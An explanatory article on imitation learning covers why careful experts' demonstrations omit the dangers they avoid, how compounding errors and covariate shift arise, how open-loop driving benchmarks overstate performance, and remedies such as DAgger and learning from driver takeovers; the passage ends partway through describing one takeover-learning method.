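# Learning from careful experts: why imitators miss the reasons for avoidance, and which remedies work

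## What a careful expert's record leaves out

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of someone who already does it well. It suits tasks that people can perform but struggle to specify, and tasks where learning by trial and error would hurt somebody. Driving is among the oldest applications. In the late 1980s, a system called ALVINN learned to turn images of the road into steering commands (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). Engineers now also use imitation learning for robot arms, industrial equipment and medical decisions, and developers of language models use it when they train a model on well-written answers.

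The expert is the person or program whose behaviour is recorded, and the imitator is the program that learns from the record. Competent experts rarely have accidents, so almost everything in their records goes right. Much of their skill lies in avoiding trouble, but the records contain very little about what that trouble would have been.

### How an imitator learns

A policy is a rule that takes an observation, such as a camera image and a speedometer reading, and returns an action, such as a steering angle. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) uses the standard notation π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. A demonstration is the sequence of states and actions from one recorded run of the expert.

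Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. It cuts them up into separate pairs of state and action and treats the whole thing as a prediction exercise: given the state, guess what the expert did. If the record holds M pairs, training searches for the policy parameters θ that make the average error smallest:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j,\theta)\big)$$

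Here f(s_j, θ) is the policy's output in the j-th recorded state, and a_j is what the expert did there. The loss ℓ grows with the mismatch between the two. For a continuous action such as speed, the usual loss is the squared difference. For a choice among separate options, it is −ln π(a_j | s_j), which rises as the policy gives the expert's choice less probability.

The average covers only states that the expert visited, so errors in other states don't add to the training loss. The formula also has no term for consequences. If the expert drove at 20 km/h and the policy proposes 25 km/h, the squared loss is 25, whether the street was empty or a child stood at the kerb.

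### Zero out of zero

Suppose a driver always slows down when passing a parked bus, because a pedestrian might step out from behind it. The driver has done this 10,000 times, at about 20 km/h on streets where traffic moves at 50, and has never hit anyone. An imitator trained on the log will learn to slow beside buses, at least those that look like the ones in the log. But it cannot learn from the log how dangerous it would be not to slow. The log contains no collisions at full speed only because it contains no passes at full speed.

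If each slow pass carries a collision risk p, the chance of n passes without a collision is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for judging the risk of complications they have not yet seen. Ten thousand slow passes without a collision therefore put the risk per pass below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The log contains no full-speed passes, so for them n is 0 and (1 − p)^0 equals 1 for every p, which makes the log equally consistent with a harmless manoeuvre and a certain collision.

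The set of states and actions that occur in the data is the support of the data. Slow passes lie inside it and full-speed passes outside. An action can be outside the support because it is dangerous and the expert avoids it, but also because it is useless, or because the occasion for it never arose. The bus driver's log has a case of each:

| Manoeuvre beside the parked bus | Times in the log | Collisions in the log | Why it is absent |
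|---|---|---|---|
| Pass slowly | 10,000 | 0 | (present) |
| Pass at full speed | 0 | 0 | Dangerous |
| Flash the headlights at the empty bus | 0 | 0 | Useless |
| Reverse away as the bus rolls backwards | 0 | 0 | No bus ever rolled |

The bottom three rows differ only in the last column, which the log doesn't record. If a designer treats actions missing from the log as prohibited, the car won't back away from a rolling bus, but if the designer treats them as permitted, the car could pass at 50. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) describes this problem in its title. The visited states are labeled positive, meaning "allowed", and all the others are unlabeled.

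Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they compare treatments using hospital records, and they distinguish absence by rule from absence by chance. A primer for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, gives the example of clot-dissolving drugs, which guidelines rule out for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. However long a registry runs, it will contain no such patients who received the drugs. Guidelines also rule out surgical clot removal for patients without a blockage in a large vessel, presumably because there is nothing to remove. A treatment can therefore be absent by rule because it is dangerous or because it is useless. Absence by chance, where patients could have received a treatment but none happened to, is a milder problem.

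More data helps only with the gaps that arose by chance. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains this in terms of support, which in strict statistical usage covers every combination with a non-zero probability, whether or not it has appeared yet. Another 10,000 bus passes might include a bus that rolls backwards, but they will not include a pass at full speed, because the driver's caution rules it out. A hospital researcher can at least look up the guideline, whereas the driver may never have written the rule down.

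### Two filters

Survivorship bias is error from learning only from the cases that came through safely. The standard example comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald estimated the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage on those that returned. The military was inclined to protect the parts where returning planes showed the most hits. Wald assumed that hits in combat fell evenly, so he inferred that hits tended to be fatal in the parts where returning planes showed few. *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, by Casselman, traces this account to Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis and finds that the advice about armour in popular versions does not appear in Wald's own memoranda.

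Wald knew how many planes were missing, but the designer of an imitator usually has no count of the cases missing from an expert's record. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (reprinted 1980) gives an example in which 400 planes fly and 380 return. If earlier hits do not weaken a plane, these counts and the damage on the returning planes imply that each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing a plane down. Nobody can do the same calculation for the full-speed passes that a careful driver never made.

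Dangerous cases drop out of a record at two points, starting with the expert's own behaviour. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes how this happens in driving. Crashes are rare and too risky to stage in large numbers, and the drivers and safety operators who collect the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. The logs contain occasional risky moments, but these almost always end safely.

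The people who compile the dataset then remove more. When Dauner and colleagues (2024) built *NAVSIM*, a widely used driving benchmark, they dropped scenes in which the human driver's trajectory scored below 0.8 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1. They wanted to remove annotation errors, but a score threshold cannot distinguish a badly labelled scene from a badly driven one. A later audit, *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026), rescored all 103,288 human trajectories in the training set with the published formula and found 34 below 0.8.

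Some robotics projects filter more strictly. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026), a project on robot hands, added a grasping run to its dataset only if the controller that produced it then succeeded in five out of five further attempts. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes discarding failed and near-failed runs as frequent across the field, and Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, calls it routine among developers of language-model agents.

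People who compile training data have a decent reason to leave out failed runs. Behaviour cloning treats every action in the data as one to copy and has no way to mark an action as one to avoid, so training on a failed run teaches the model to repeat the failure. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives this justification for keeping only the runs that solved the task.

An expert's caution leaves a risk unknown, but deleting accidents from the record makes the risk look known and low. Suppose a reckless driver passes parked buses at full speed 1,000 times and hits someone on 20 of those passes, and whoever compiles the log removes those 20. The log now holds 980 full-speed passes and no collisions, so the rule of three puts the risk below about 0.3%, when it is really 2%. Scobee and Sastry (2019) model this distortion in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement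 Learning*. In their equations, if an action leads to a forbidden state with probability p, a fraction p of its occurrences never reaches the record.

A compiler who kept the files of deleted runs can restore them and label them. But someone has to produce the runs that the expert never made, perhaps in a simulator or by letting the imitator make its own mistakes under supervision.

### Tests that share the gap

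The easiest kind of test to run, the open-loop test, does not expose this problem. It compares the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones, usually on demonstrations that the developers held back from training, and never lets the policy act. Those demonstrations come from the same careful driver as the training data, so they also contain no full-speed passes, and an imitator that has not learned what to do at 50 km/h beside a bus can still get a perfect score. In a closed-loop test the policy does act, generally in a simulator for safety, and each new scene follows from its earlier actions, including its errors. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls closed-loop testing the more faithful measure of driving for that reason.

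Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, measured how far results from the two kinds of test can diverge on an ordinary manoeuvre, the turn at a junction. In NAVSIM, a model produces a four-second plan from a logged moment, and the benchmark simulates how the plan would go. This does more than compare actions, but the model is tested only from states that the human driver reached, and it never sees a view that its own plan produced. On NAVSIM's turns, four leading models made successful plans 86–95% of the time. When the same models drove turns in three photorealistic closed-loop simulators, they passed 9–68% of the time, depending on the model and simulator, even though the scoring rule was more lenient. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100% of the time, so the turns were drivable.

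Open-loop scores do give some indication of how well a model drives in closed loop. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published NAVSIM results for eight methods with their results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 simulated routes, and found a rank correlation of 0.90, although some methods ranked in reversed order. Eight methods is a small sample, and a rank correlation measures whether the models are in the same order, not how often they fail. NAVSIM could therefore rank models fairly well and still greatly overstate how well all of them drive. Among the components of the NAVSIM score, progress along the route correlated with closed-loop success at 0.83, but collision avoidance at only 0.45. One plausible reason is that nearly every policy avoids a collision in situations a careful driver has chosen, so the collision count barely distinguishes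 good policies from bad ones.

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), closed-loop success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy meets when it runs, so low imitation error does not guarantee it.

### What the imitator goes without

The driver's log lacks several kinds of information that an imitator needs to pass a stopped bus safely. The driver never arrives beside a bus at 50 km/h, so an imitator whose small errors compound until it does has no example of how to recover. If most of the buses had their hazard lights on, the imitator may learn to slow for the lights, a case of causal confusion, and drive past a bus without slowing when its lights are off. Sometimes the driver slowed further after noticing feet under the bus, which the camera did not pick up, so the log holds different actions for what look like identical scenes. The 10,000 passes fit a rule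 about buses just as well as a rule about anything large enough to hide a person, so they don't establish which constraint the driver was obeying. A world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow from a given action, will also tend to predict a safe ending for a full-speed pass, since its training data contain only safe endings.

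## How small errors lead to states the expert never visited

Dean Pomerleau, who built the road-following system ALVINN, saw a problem with training it on a person's driving. The network would sometimes stray from the middle of the road and have to steer back, but a person who never strays gives no examples of steering back.

The general name for this problem is covariate shift, a difference between the states in the training data and the states the imitator encounters when it acts. A policy that steers badly changes what its camera records a moment later, whereas a program that misreads one X-ray still gets the same next X-ray.

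In the parked bus example, suppose the expert always begins braking 40 m before the bus, and the imitator begins slightly late. At 30 m the imitator is doing 38 km/h, where the expert was usually doing 35. The log contains only a few approaches like that, so the imitator's next action is decent but less accurate than usual. It brakes a little too gently again, and at 20 m it is doing 33 km/h, where the expert never exceeded 28. The log contains no examples of this state, so the imitator's action depends on how its network happens to extrapolate.

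### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let T be the number of decisions in a run. Let ε be the rate at which the imitator's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1 (say, 1 for every step off the road), and J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under policy π. Writing π* for the expert and π̂ for the imitator, the bound is

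$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The proof rests on one observation, which is easiest to see when the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert would have reached. If ε_t is the error rate at step t, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. The expert's record says nothing about what happens after that, so assume the worst: each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps, counting the mistake itself, costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives

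$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T\cdot T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

Now take a run of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%. If the imitator never recovers, the chance that it is still on course after t steps is 0.99^t, and the expected number of steps off course is

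$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37$$

An imitator that recovers immediately spends about 1 step off course, while one that takes ten steps to recover each time spends about 9. These imitators have the same error rate in the expert's states, so they would score the same on held-out demonstrations.

The bound here is 100 steps, which is uninformative because the run has only 100 steps. It is more informative when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, the imitator that never recovers spends 4.9 steps off course in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course.

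Even a short drive involves many decisions. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small policy that makes 20 decisions a second in a driving simulator, or 1,200 a minute. For the quadratic bound to guarantee less than one extra bad step per minute, the error rate would have to be below 1 in 1.44 million. Kieto's validation set has 71,108 examples. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on that many independent examples would only show that the error rate was below about 1 in 24,000.

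In most tasks, a mistake does less harm than the bound assumes. Theorists measure this harm with a recoverability parameter μ, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When μ is small, methods such as DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the imitator reaches, can replace one factor of T in the bound with μ. The classical analysis gives no such guarantee for plain cloning, because its training data may not include recoveries from mistakes.

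### When the length of the run stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning from a fixed record can do better at long tasks than many researchers had inferred from the quadratic bound when training uses the log loss, −ln π(a | s). The probability of a whole run is a product of the probabilities of its steps, so minimising the summed log loss picks the policy under which the expert's complete runs are most likely.

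One argument counts runs instead of steps. Let D be the share of runs in which the imitator would disagree with the expert at least once, and let R be the largest total reward a run can earn. The imitator's average reward is then at most R × D below the expert's. D is the same whether the expert or the imitator is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. An estimate of D from the expert's record therefore also holds for the imitator's own runs, with no extra penalty for covariate shift.

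This doesn't rescue the imitator with a 1% error rate, which makes at least one mistake in 63% of its 100-step runs. The new part is how fast D shrinks with more data. For a deterministic expert, a finite set Π of candidate policies and n demonstrations, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where J now stands for reward, so higher is better. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the imitator loses at most 8.5% of R. T does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee is the same for runs of 100 steps and runs of 10,000. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T, which is still much better than T².

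The guarantee depends on the policy using one rule, or at least shared parameters, throughout the run. With a separate rule for every step, ln|Π| grows with T and the quadratic dependence returns. The expert also has to be deterministic. If the expert acts partly at random and every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T².

The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the expert's rule must be among the candidate policies. For example, no policy that sees only the camera images can represent the rule followed by the driver who noticed feet under the bus. If the best available candidate still errs at some fixed rate, the classical version of cloning, which counts mismatched actions, can again lose that rate times R times T, however much data it gets.

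Foster and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by giving the expert and the imitator the same network design. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run on a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did on a text task that involved closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert's rule becoming more complex as length increases.

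### When small deviations grow exponentially

A steering angle can take any value in a range, and an imitator that is off by a thousandth of a degree has still disagreed with the expert. Counted this way, the imitator disagrees in every run, so D is 1 and the guarantee rules nothing out. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that more data need not help, because a learner given n exact examples of a smooth function can get within about 1/n of it and still be expected to match it exactly almost nowhere. With continuous actions, the outcome depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow during the run.

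Consider someone who reverses a trailer perfectly straight. The recording shows a straight trailer and a straight steering wheel. It doesn't show which way to turn the wheel when the trailer starts to swing, and the swing gets worse if nobody corrects it. A one-dimensional version of the problem, adapted from theirs, has a deviation x that changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,\xi\,x_t + u_t$$

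where u is the action and ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert knows which, and would cancel any deviation at once. But in the recorded runs x is always 0, so u is always 0 too, and the imitator cannot work out ξ.

Close to zero, any smooth deterministic policy behaves like u = kx, ignoring a constant offset. Each step then multiplies the deviation by k + 1.1 or k − 1.1, depending on ξ, and no value of k puts both factors between −1 and 1. If the imitator makes the cautious choice, k = 0, a deviation of 1 mm grows to 12 cm after 50 steps and 14 m after 100.

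In this small example, an imitator with a memory can avoid the problem by trying one correction, observing the result and inferring ξ. Simchowitz and colleagues construct unstable systems with more dimensions in which no such method works. For any algorithm given only the expert's own runs, there is a system in the family on which the excess cost is at least a constant times 2^T times the error in the expert's states, up to a ceiling. Their construction needs at least 43 dimensions for a run of 100 steps. Ten extra steps multiply the bound by about 1,000, so the imitator's error would have to be about 1,000 times smaller to keep the bound the same.

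Their result for stable systems is more surprising. In a stable system, the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself, as it does when the trailer is towed forwards. They still prove growth of at least 1.05^T, again up to a ceiling, for policies that are smooth, have no memory and use the same randomness in every state. A factor of 1.05 per step comes to about 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

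Copying an expert can be worse than doing nothing because the copied actions can cut a link that keeps the system stable. The core of the proof uses two systems, each with a two-component state. One system is stable only because its components feed into each other, and the expert's recorded actions cut one of those links. An imitator that copies the actions also cuts the link, so it must add its own correction, of strength a, to the first component. The recorded runs that reveal the link keep the first component at zero, so they look identical in both systems, and the imitator has to use the same a for both. With one choice of constants, each step multiplies the first component by a + 1.2 in one system and by a − 0.95 in the other. Whatever the value of a, the deviation then grows by at least 7.5% a step in at least one of them.

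Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a system of this kind. Ordinary cloning's validation loss fell during training, but its performance in actual runs got worse. The system damps out the effects of purely random actions, so over time they did better than every learned policy.

More elaborate policies helped, including those that use action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time without observing the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable. For unstable systems, they instead add noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the data include some recoveries.

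This fits a positive result from Simchowitz and colleagues. If the expert reliably corrects disturbances, and the states in its record spread out smoothly in every direction, plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error, even in systems that would be unstable without the expert. A careful expert who keeps to a narrow path produces a record with very little of that spread.

Many robot policies sort continuous actions into a finite set of bins, which makes exact matching possible again but adds a rounding error at every step. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the damage from rounding grows only polynomially with the number of steps T if the system is stable around the expert's runs and the policy gives nearly the same probabilities to each action in nearby states.

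The theorems are compatible because they assume different things:

| Result | Actions | Main assumptions | Effect of run length T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Exact match possible | Fixed error rate ε in the expert's states | Excess cost at most T²ε |
| Foster and colleagues | Exact match possible | Log loss; deterministic expert among the candidates; shared rule for all steps | None if total reward is capped; otherwise proportional to T |
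| Cao and Xie | Continuous, sorted into bins | Stable around the expert's runs; probabilities change smoothly | Rounding damage at most polynomial |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, spread-out data | Continuous | Expert corrects disturbances; its states spread in all directions | At most polynomial |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable system | Continuous | Unknown dynamics; smooth policy without memory | At least 1.05^T in the worst case, up to a ceiling |
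| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable system | Continuous | Unknown dynamics; any algorithm | At least 2^T in the worst case, up to a ceiling |

A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so it can match its demonstrations exactly and the more favourable theory can apply. Robots and cars have continuous actions, so they are at greater risk of compounding errors. But the exponential results describe the worst system in a family, and errors probably grow more slowly in most real systems. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, an imitator controlling a walking figure did not get worse on longer runs, even though the figure's joint movements were continuous.

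### Why held-out error does not reveal the problem

A test on held-out demonstrations doesn't measure how well an imitator recovers from errors. With a 1% chance of error at each step, an imitator would average about 1 step off the expert's path in a 100-step run if it recovered immediately, but about 37 if it never recovered. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* notes that in earlier research, the usual distance errors between planned and recorded paths didn't correlate reliably with closed-loop driving scores.

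The policy that Kieto trained had an average steering error of 0.013 on validation data, on a scale from −1 to 1. This low error is weak evidence of whether the policy would drive well, because the validation data came from the same recordings as the training data, and about 89% of the whole dataset was straight driving. Errors on right turns were about twice as high as on straight road.

The policy then drove for hours without a collision on simulated roads with no other cars or pedestrians. Kieto watched these runs but did not log them as a benchmark. Kieto reports that an early version, trained on seven minutes of driving, had crashed in about one run in ten. The final version learned from 3.3 hours of recordings, which Kieto planned so that they would cover every available turn.

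Better coverage is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the amount of data also changed, and the expert changed from a person at a keyboard to the simulator's autopilot. Kieto has proposed a controlled comparison but has not yet run it. The recordings also started with the car up to 25 cm off centre and up to 3° askew, so they contained small recoveries that ordinary careful driving might lack.

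Gao and colleagues tested driving models on turns at junctions and measured covariate shift more directly. For a model called garage, they checked whether the point it planned to reach two seconds later lay within a 1-metre corridor around the human driver's path. The point fell outside the corridor on 2–3% of frames when the model planned from positions the human had reached inside junctions, and on 12% when it drove on from its own positions.

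They also turned the car by 4° as it entered a junction, which made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. This happened only when the car was turned towards one side, and that side differed between models. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused 1 failure in 176 runs. They then took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°. With this correction, 36 of the turns succeeded, compared with 3 when the rotation had a random sign.

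The same kind of drift did much less harm on straight roads. In one simulator, four models passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns of the same length. According to Gao and colleagues, the models drift on straight roads too, but there they recover by steering back.

Covariate shift explains only part of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop tests. Guan and colleagues point out that open-loop tests also penalise sensible alternatives to what the human did, and often leave out how other road users would react. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) found another cause, which is that some plans are too jerky for a car to follow. When they smoothed the plans of a model called VaVAM, its closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100, although the average distance from the human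 path changed by only 3 cm.

In the same simulator, VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in drives it completed (2.0 m). This suggests that distance from the human path is a poor measure of safety. It doesn't show that staying close to the path is dangerous, because the two groups of drives involved different situations.

A closed-loop test can also miss the problem if something other than the model corrects the errors. Bench2Drive, the benchmark of simulated routes, passes each model's plan to a controller that turns it into steering. *Comfortably Stuck*, an audit of the benchmark, found that the default controller often discarded the model's steering and aimed at the next point on the route instead, which would correct the course of a model that had drifted. In some scenarios, the controller did this in more than half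 of all frames.

The auditors removed this feature and reran two widely cited models on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it no longer completed any route successfully. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49, so only UniAD had depended on the controller's help. The auditors also tested a dummy driver that ignored its sensors, drove at 5 metres a second and steered towards the next route point. It scored 48.57, within five points of both models' original scores. Any published Bench2Drive score obtained with the default controller may include the same help, which could also affect the benchmark's rank correlation with NAVSIM.

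## Expert corrections on the imitator's own mistakes

One remedy for covariate shift is to run the imitator until it drifts, then record what the expert would do next. *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) describes the general pattern as a loop: train a policy on demonstrations, run it, collect a person's corrections, add them to the data, and retrain.

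Corrections add states that the expert's own runs never reached, but they usually don't include the expert's reasons. If an instructor tells a learner to brake beside a parked bus, the learner gets a better action but still has to work out that the instructor was worried about a pedestrian who might be hidden behind the bus, rather than an irrelevant feature such as the bus's color.

### The DAgger algorithm

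Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the standard version, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). It works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first imitator on the record.
2. Let the current imitator do the task for one or more runs of T steps.
3. For every state in those runs, ask the expert which action they would have taken, and store the state with the expert's answer.
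4. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new imitator on the combined data.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N rounds, then keep the imitator that does best in validation.

The expert's answers in step 3 become training data, but they do not control the car. If the imitator is doing 38 km/h where the expert was usually doing 35, the imitator keeps driving, and the expert's answer adds an example of what to do at 38 to the data. The algorithm can also let the expert drive at a random share of steps in the early rounds, because a poor policy reaches states that a better one will never reach. Ross and colleagues found that it often worked best to let the expert drive only in the first round.

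Their guarantee comes from comparing hybrid runs, in which the imitator acts for a while and the expert then finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, in a state that the imitator itself reached. If the imitator's action matches the expert's, the expected cost stays the same. If it doesn't, the cost rises by at most the recoverability parameter μ, because the expert takes over straight afterwards. It takes T such moves to get from a run that is all expert to one that is all imitator, so

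$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T\varepsilon$$

where ε is now the error rate in the imitator's own states. The cost grows with T, where the bound for cloning grows with T². For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 1 extra bad step if the expert can repair any error immediately, and 10 if an error costs ten steps.

Ross and colleagues also prove that after a number of DAgger rounds roughly proportional to μT, at least one of the imitators has an extra cost of at most μTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Like the guarantee for cloning with the log loss, this one is of little use if the expert's rule is not among the candidate policies, because ε_N then stays high no matter how many rounds follow.

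In experiments with two video games, where mistakes can't hurt anyone, DAgger did better than earlier methods. The expert was a person for steering in a racing game and a planning program for playing Super Mario Bros.

### Errors that no expert can repair

Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead of the car. At 20 km/h, a car that brakes hard can stop in about 2 metres, ignoring reaction time, so an expert who takes over at that moment can still prevent a collision. At 50 km/h, the same braking takes about 14 metres, so the car hits the child at about 26 km/h even if the expert takes over. The mistake was approaching at 50 km/h, and it is too late to correct once the child steps out.

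Ross and colleagues point out that μ can be as large as T, the length of the run. This happens when one error can spoil every remaining step, and the bound is then about T²ε, which is no better than cloning. If the expert can recover from an error within a few steps, μ stays small. But much of a careful expert's effort goes into avoiding errors that can't be repaired, so the guarantee is weakest for the errors the expert cares about most.

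DAgger still collects useful answers in these cases, because the expert says what to do at every step of the approach, including the point 40 metres before the bus where gentle braking would have been enough. But the training loss doesn't account for the consequences of mistakes, and the expert's answers don't show which mistakes would be worst.

In a later extension called AggreVaTe, the expert finishes the run after the imitator's action, and the data record how well the rest of the run goes. But the data can only reveal the danger of driving fast past a bus if somebody lets the car do it many times, which in practice means using a simulator.

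Corrections can indirectly narrow down the expert's reason for slowing. If the imitator slows only for hazard lights, the expert will answer "slow down" beside a bus whose lights are off, which shows that hazard lights alone don't explain the expert's behavior. Each corrected mistake is more informative than another routine pass because it shows where the imitator's rule differs from the expert's. But the expert would give the same answer whether the worry was a hidden pedestrian or the bus pulling out. Telling these two reasons apart requires a scene where they call for different actions, such as one with a tall roadside hedge, which can hide a person but can't move into the road.

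### Who decides when the expert acts

DAgger needs an answer from the expert at every step and leaves an imperfect imitator in control while collecting the answers. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) names both as limitations. At 20 decisions a second, an hour of driving requires 72,000 answers. People also find it hard to give good steering commands when the car doesn't respond to them.

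Later variants call on the expert only some of the time. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the policy run and takes control when they don't like what they see. The person's actions during this takeover become the new training data. SafeDAgger calls on the expert when a second model predicts that the imitator's action is far from what the expert would do. ThriftyDAgger hands control to the expert when a state looks unfamiliar or when a learned estimate of the chance of success is too low, and it sets its thresholds to keep the number of requests within a set limit.

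| Method | Who calls on the expert | What it costs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Nobody; the expert answers at every step | An answer for every state | The imitator stays in control during its own mistakes |
| HG-DAgger | A human supervisor | Constant attention | The person takes over too late, or for no good reason |
| SafeDAgger | A model that predicts disagreement with the expert | An expert on call and a second model to train | The second model misses an error |
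| ThriftyDAgger | Estimates of unfamiliarity and risk | An expert on call, within a budget | The estimates are wrong, or the budget doesn't suit the policy's skill |

Human gating has worked well for some robot tasks. *Recova* (2026) used it on four manipulation tasks, including stacking rings and packing a pencil box, and reports that mean success rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after training on the corrections, and to 87.5% when the robot could also call on separate recovery skills. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. With only seven episodes, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could still be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence. These tasks also suit the method because mistakes such as a misplaced ring are easy to put right.

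The machine-gated methods save the supervisor's time, but they depend on the imitator being uncertain in the situations where it fails. That is least reliable when the imitator has learned the wrong cue. An imitator that slows only for hazard lights may show no uncertainty about a bus with its lights off, because the bus looks like ordinary parked traffic. A risk estimate has a similar weakness, since it has to be learned from failures and a careful expert's record contains none. *Physical AI* warns that although fewer interventions may save money, withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe.

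Luijkx and colleagues get more information from each request for help by having the robot show its plan before the teacher acts. The teacher then approves the plan, rejects it and demonstrates something else, or relabels it as a correct way to reach a different goal. An explicit approval or rejection shows whether the robot's plan would have worked, which an ordinary handover doesn't reveal. The system uses these verdicts to adjust how uncertain the robot must be before it asks for help. It also makes some requests at random, which can reveal mistakes that the robot was confident about. The method suits robots that choose among ready-made skills, such as where to grasp an object, but not robots that issue 20 steering commands a second, because no teacher could approve them that quickly.

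A rejection is still only a verdict. It tells the robot that the plan was bad and leaves out what would have happened.

### Late and needless takeovers

Drivers supervising automated cars on public roads already produce large numbers of takeovers. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tested what a driving model can learn from logs of these takeovers. Their November 2026 study used 11,162 takeover segments from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, about 4 million frames in total. Each segment ran from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after. Navigation problems accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%.

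The simplest approach is to add these segments to the training data and copy them. But the model learns to predict where the car should go over the next six seconds, and a recorded path that starts four seconds before a takeover contains four seconds of the model's own bad driving followed by two seconds of the driver's correction. A model that copies this path learns to make the mistake and then correct it.

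Needless takeovers cause a different problem. A nervous driver may brake during a lane change that was going fine, and a model that copies the driver then learns to abandon good lane changes. The log doesn't record which takeovers were necessary.

Ren and colleagues dealt with late corrections by moving them earlier. Let p_t(s) be the car's position s seconds after time t. For a shift of Δ seconds, the new path is

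$$\tau(s) = p_t(s+\Delta) - p_t(\Delta)$$

The method takes the car's path from Δ seconds later onwards and moves it back to start at the car's current position. It uses shifts of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, a 2-second shift starts the braking 28 metres sooner. The method excludes shifted paths whose starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s or whose starting heading differs by more than 30°.

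Some of the shifted paths left the road, because a swerve that fits one stretch of road may not fit the stretch before it. The researchers therefore added the deployed model's own 32 plans for each moment as further candidates, along with three randomly altered versions of each plan. They then trained a second model, the scorer, to choose among all the candidates.

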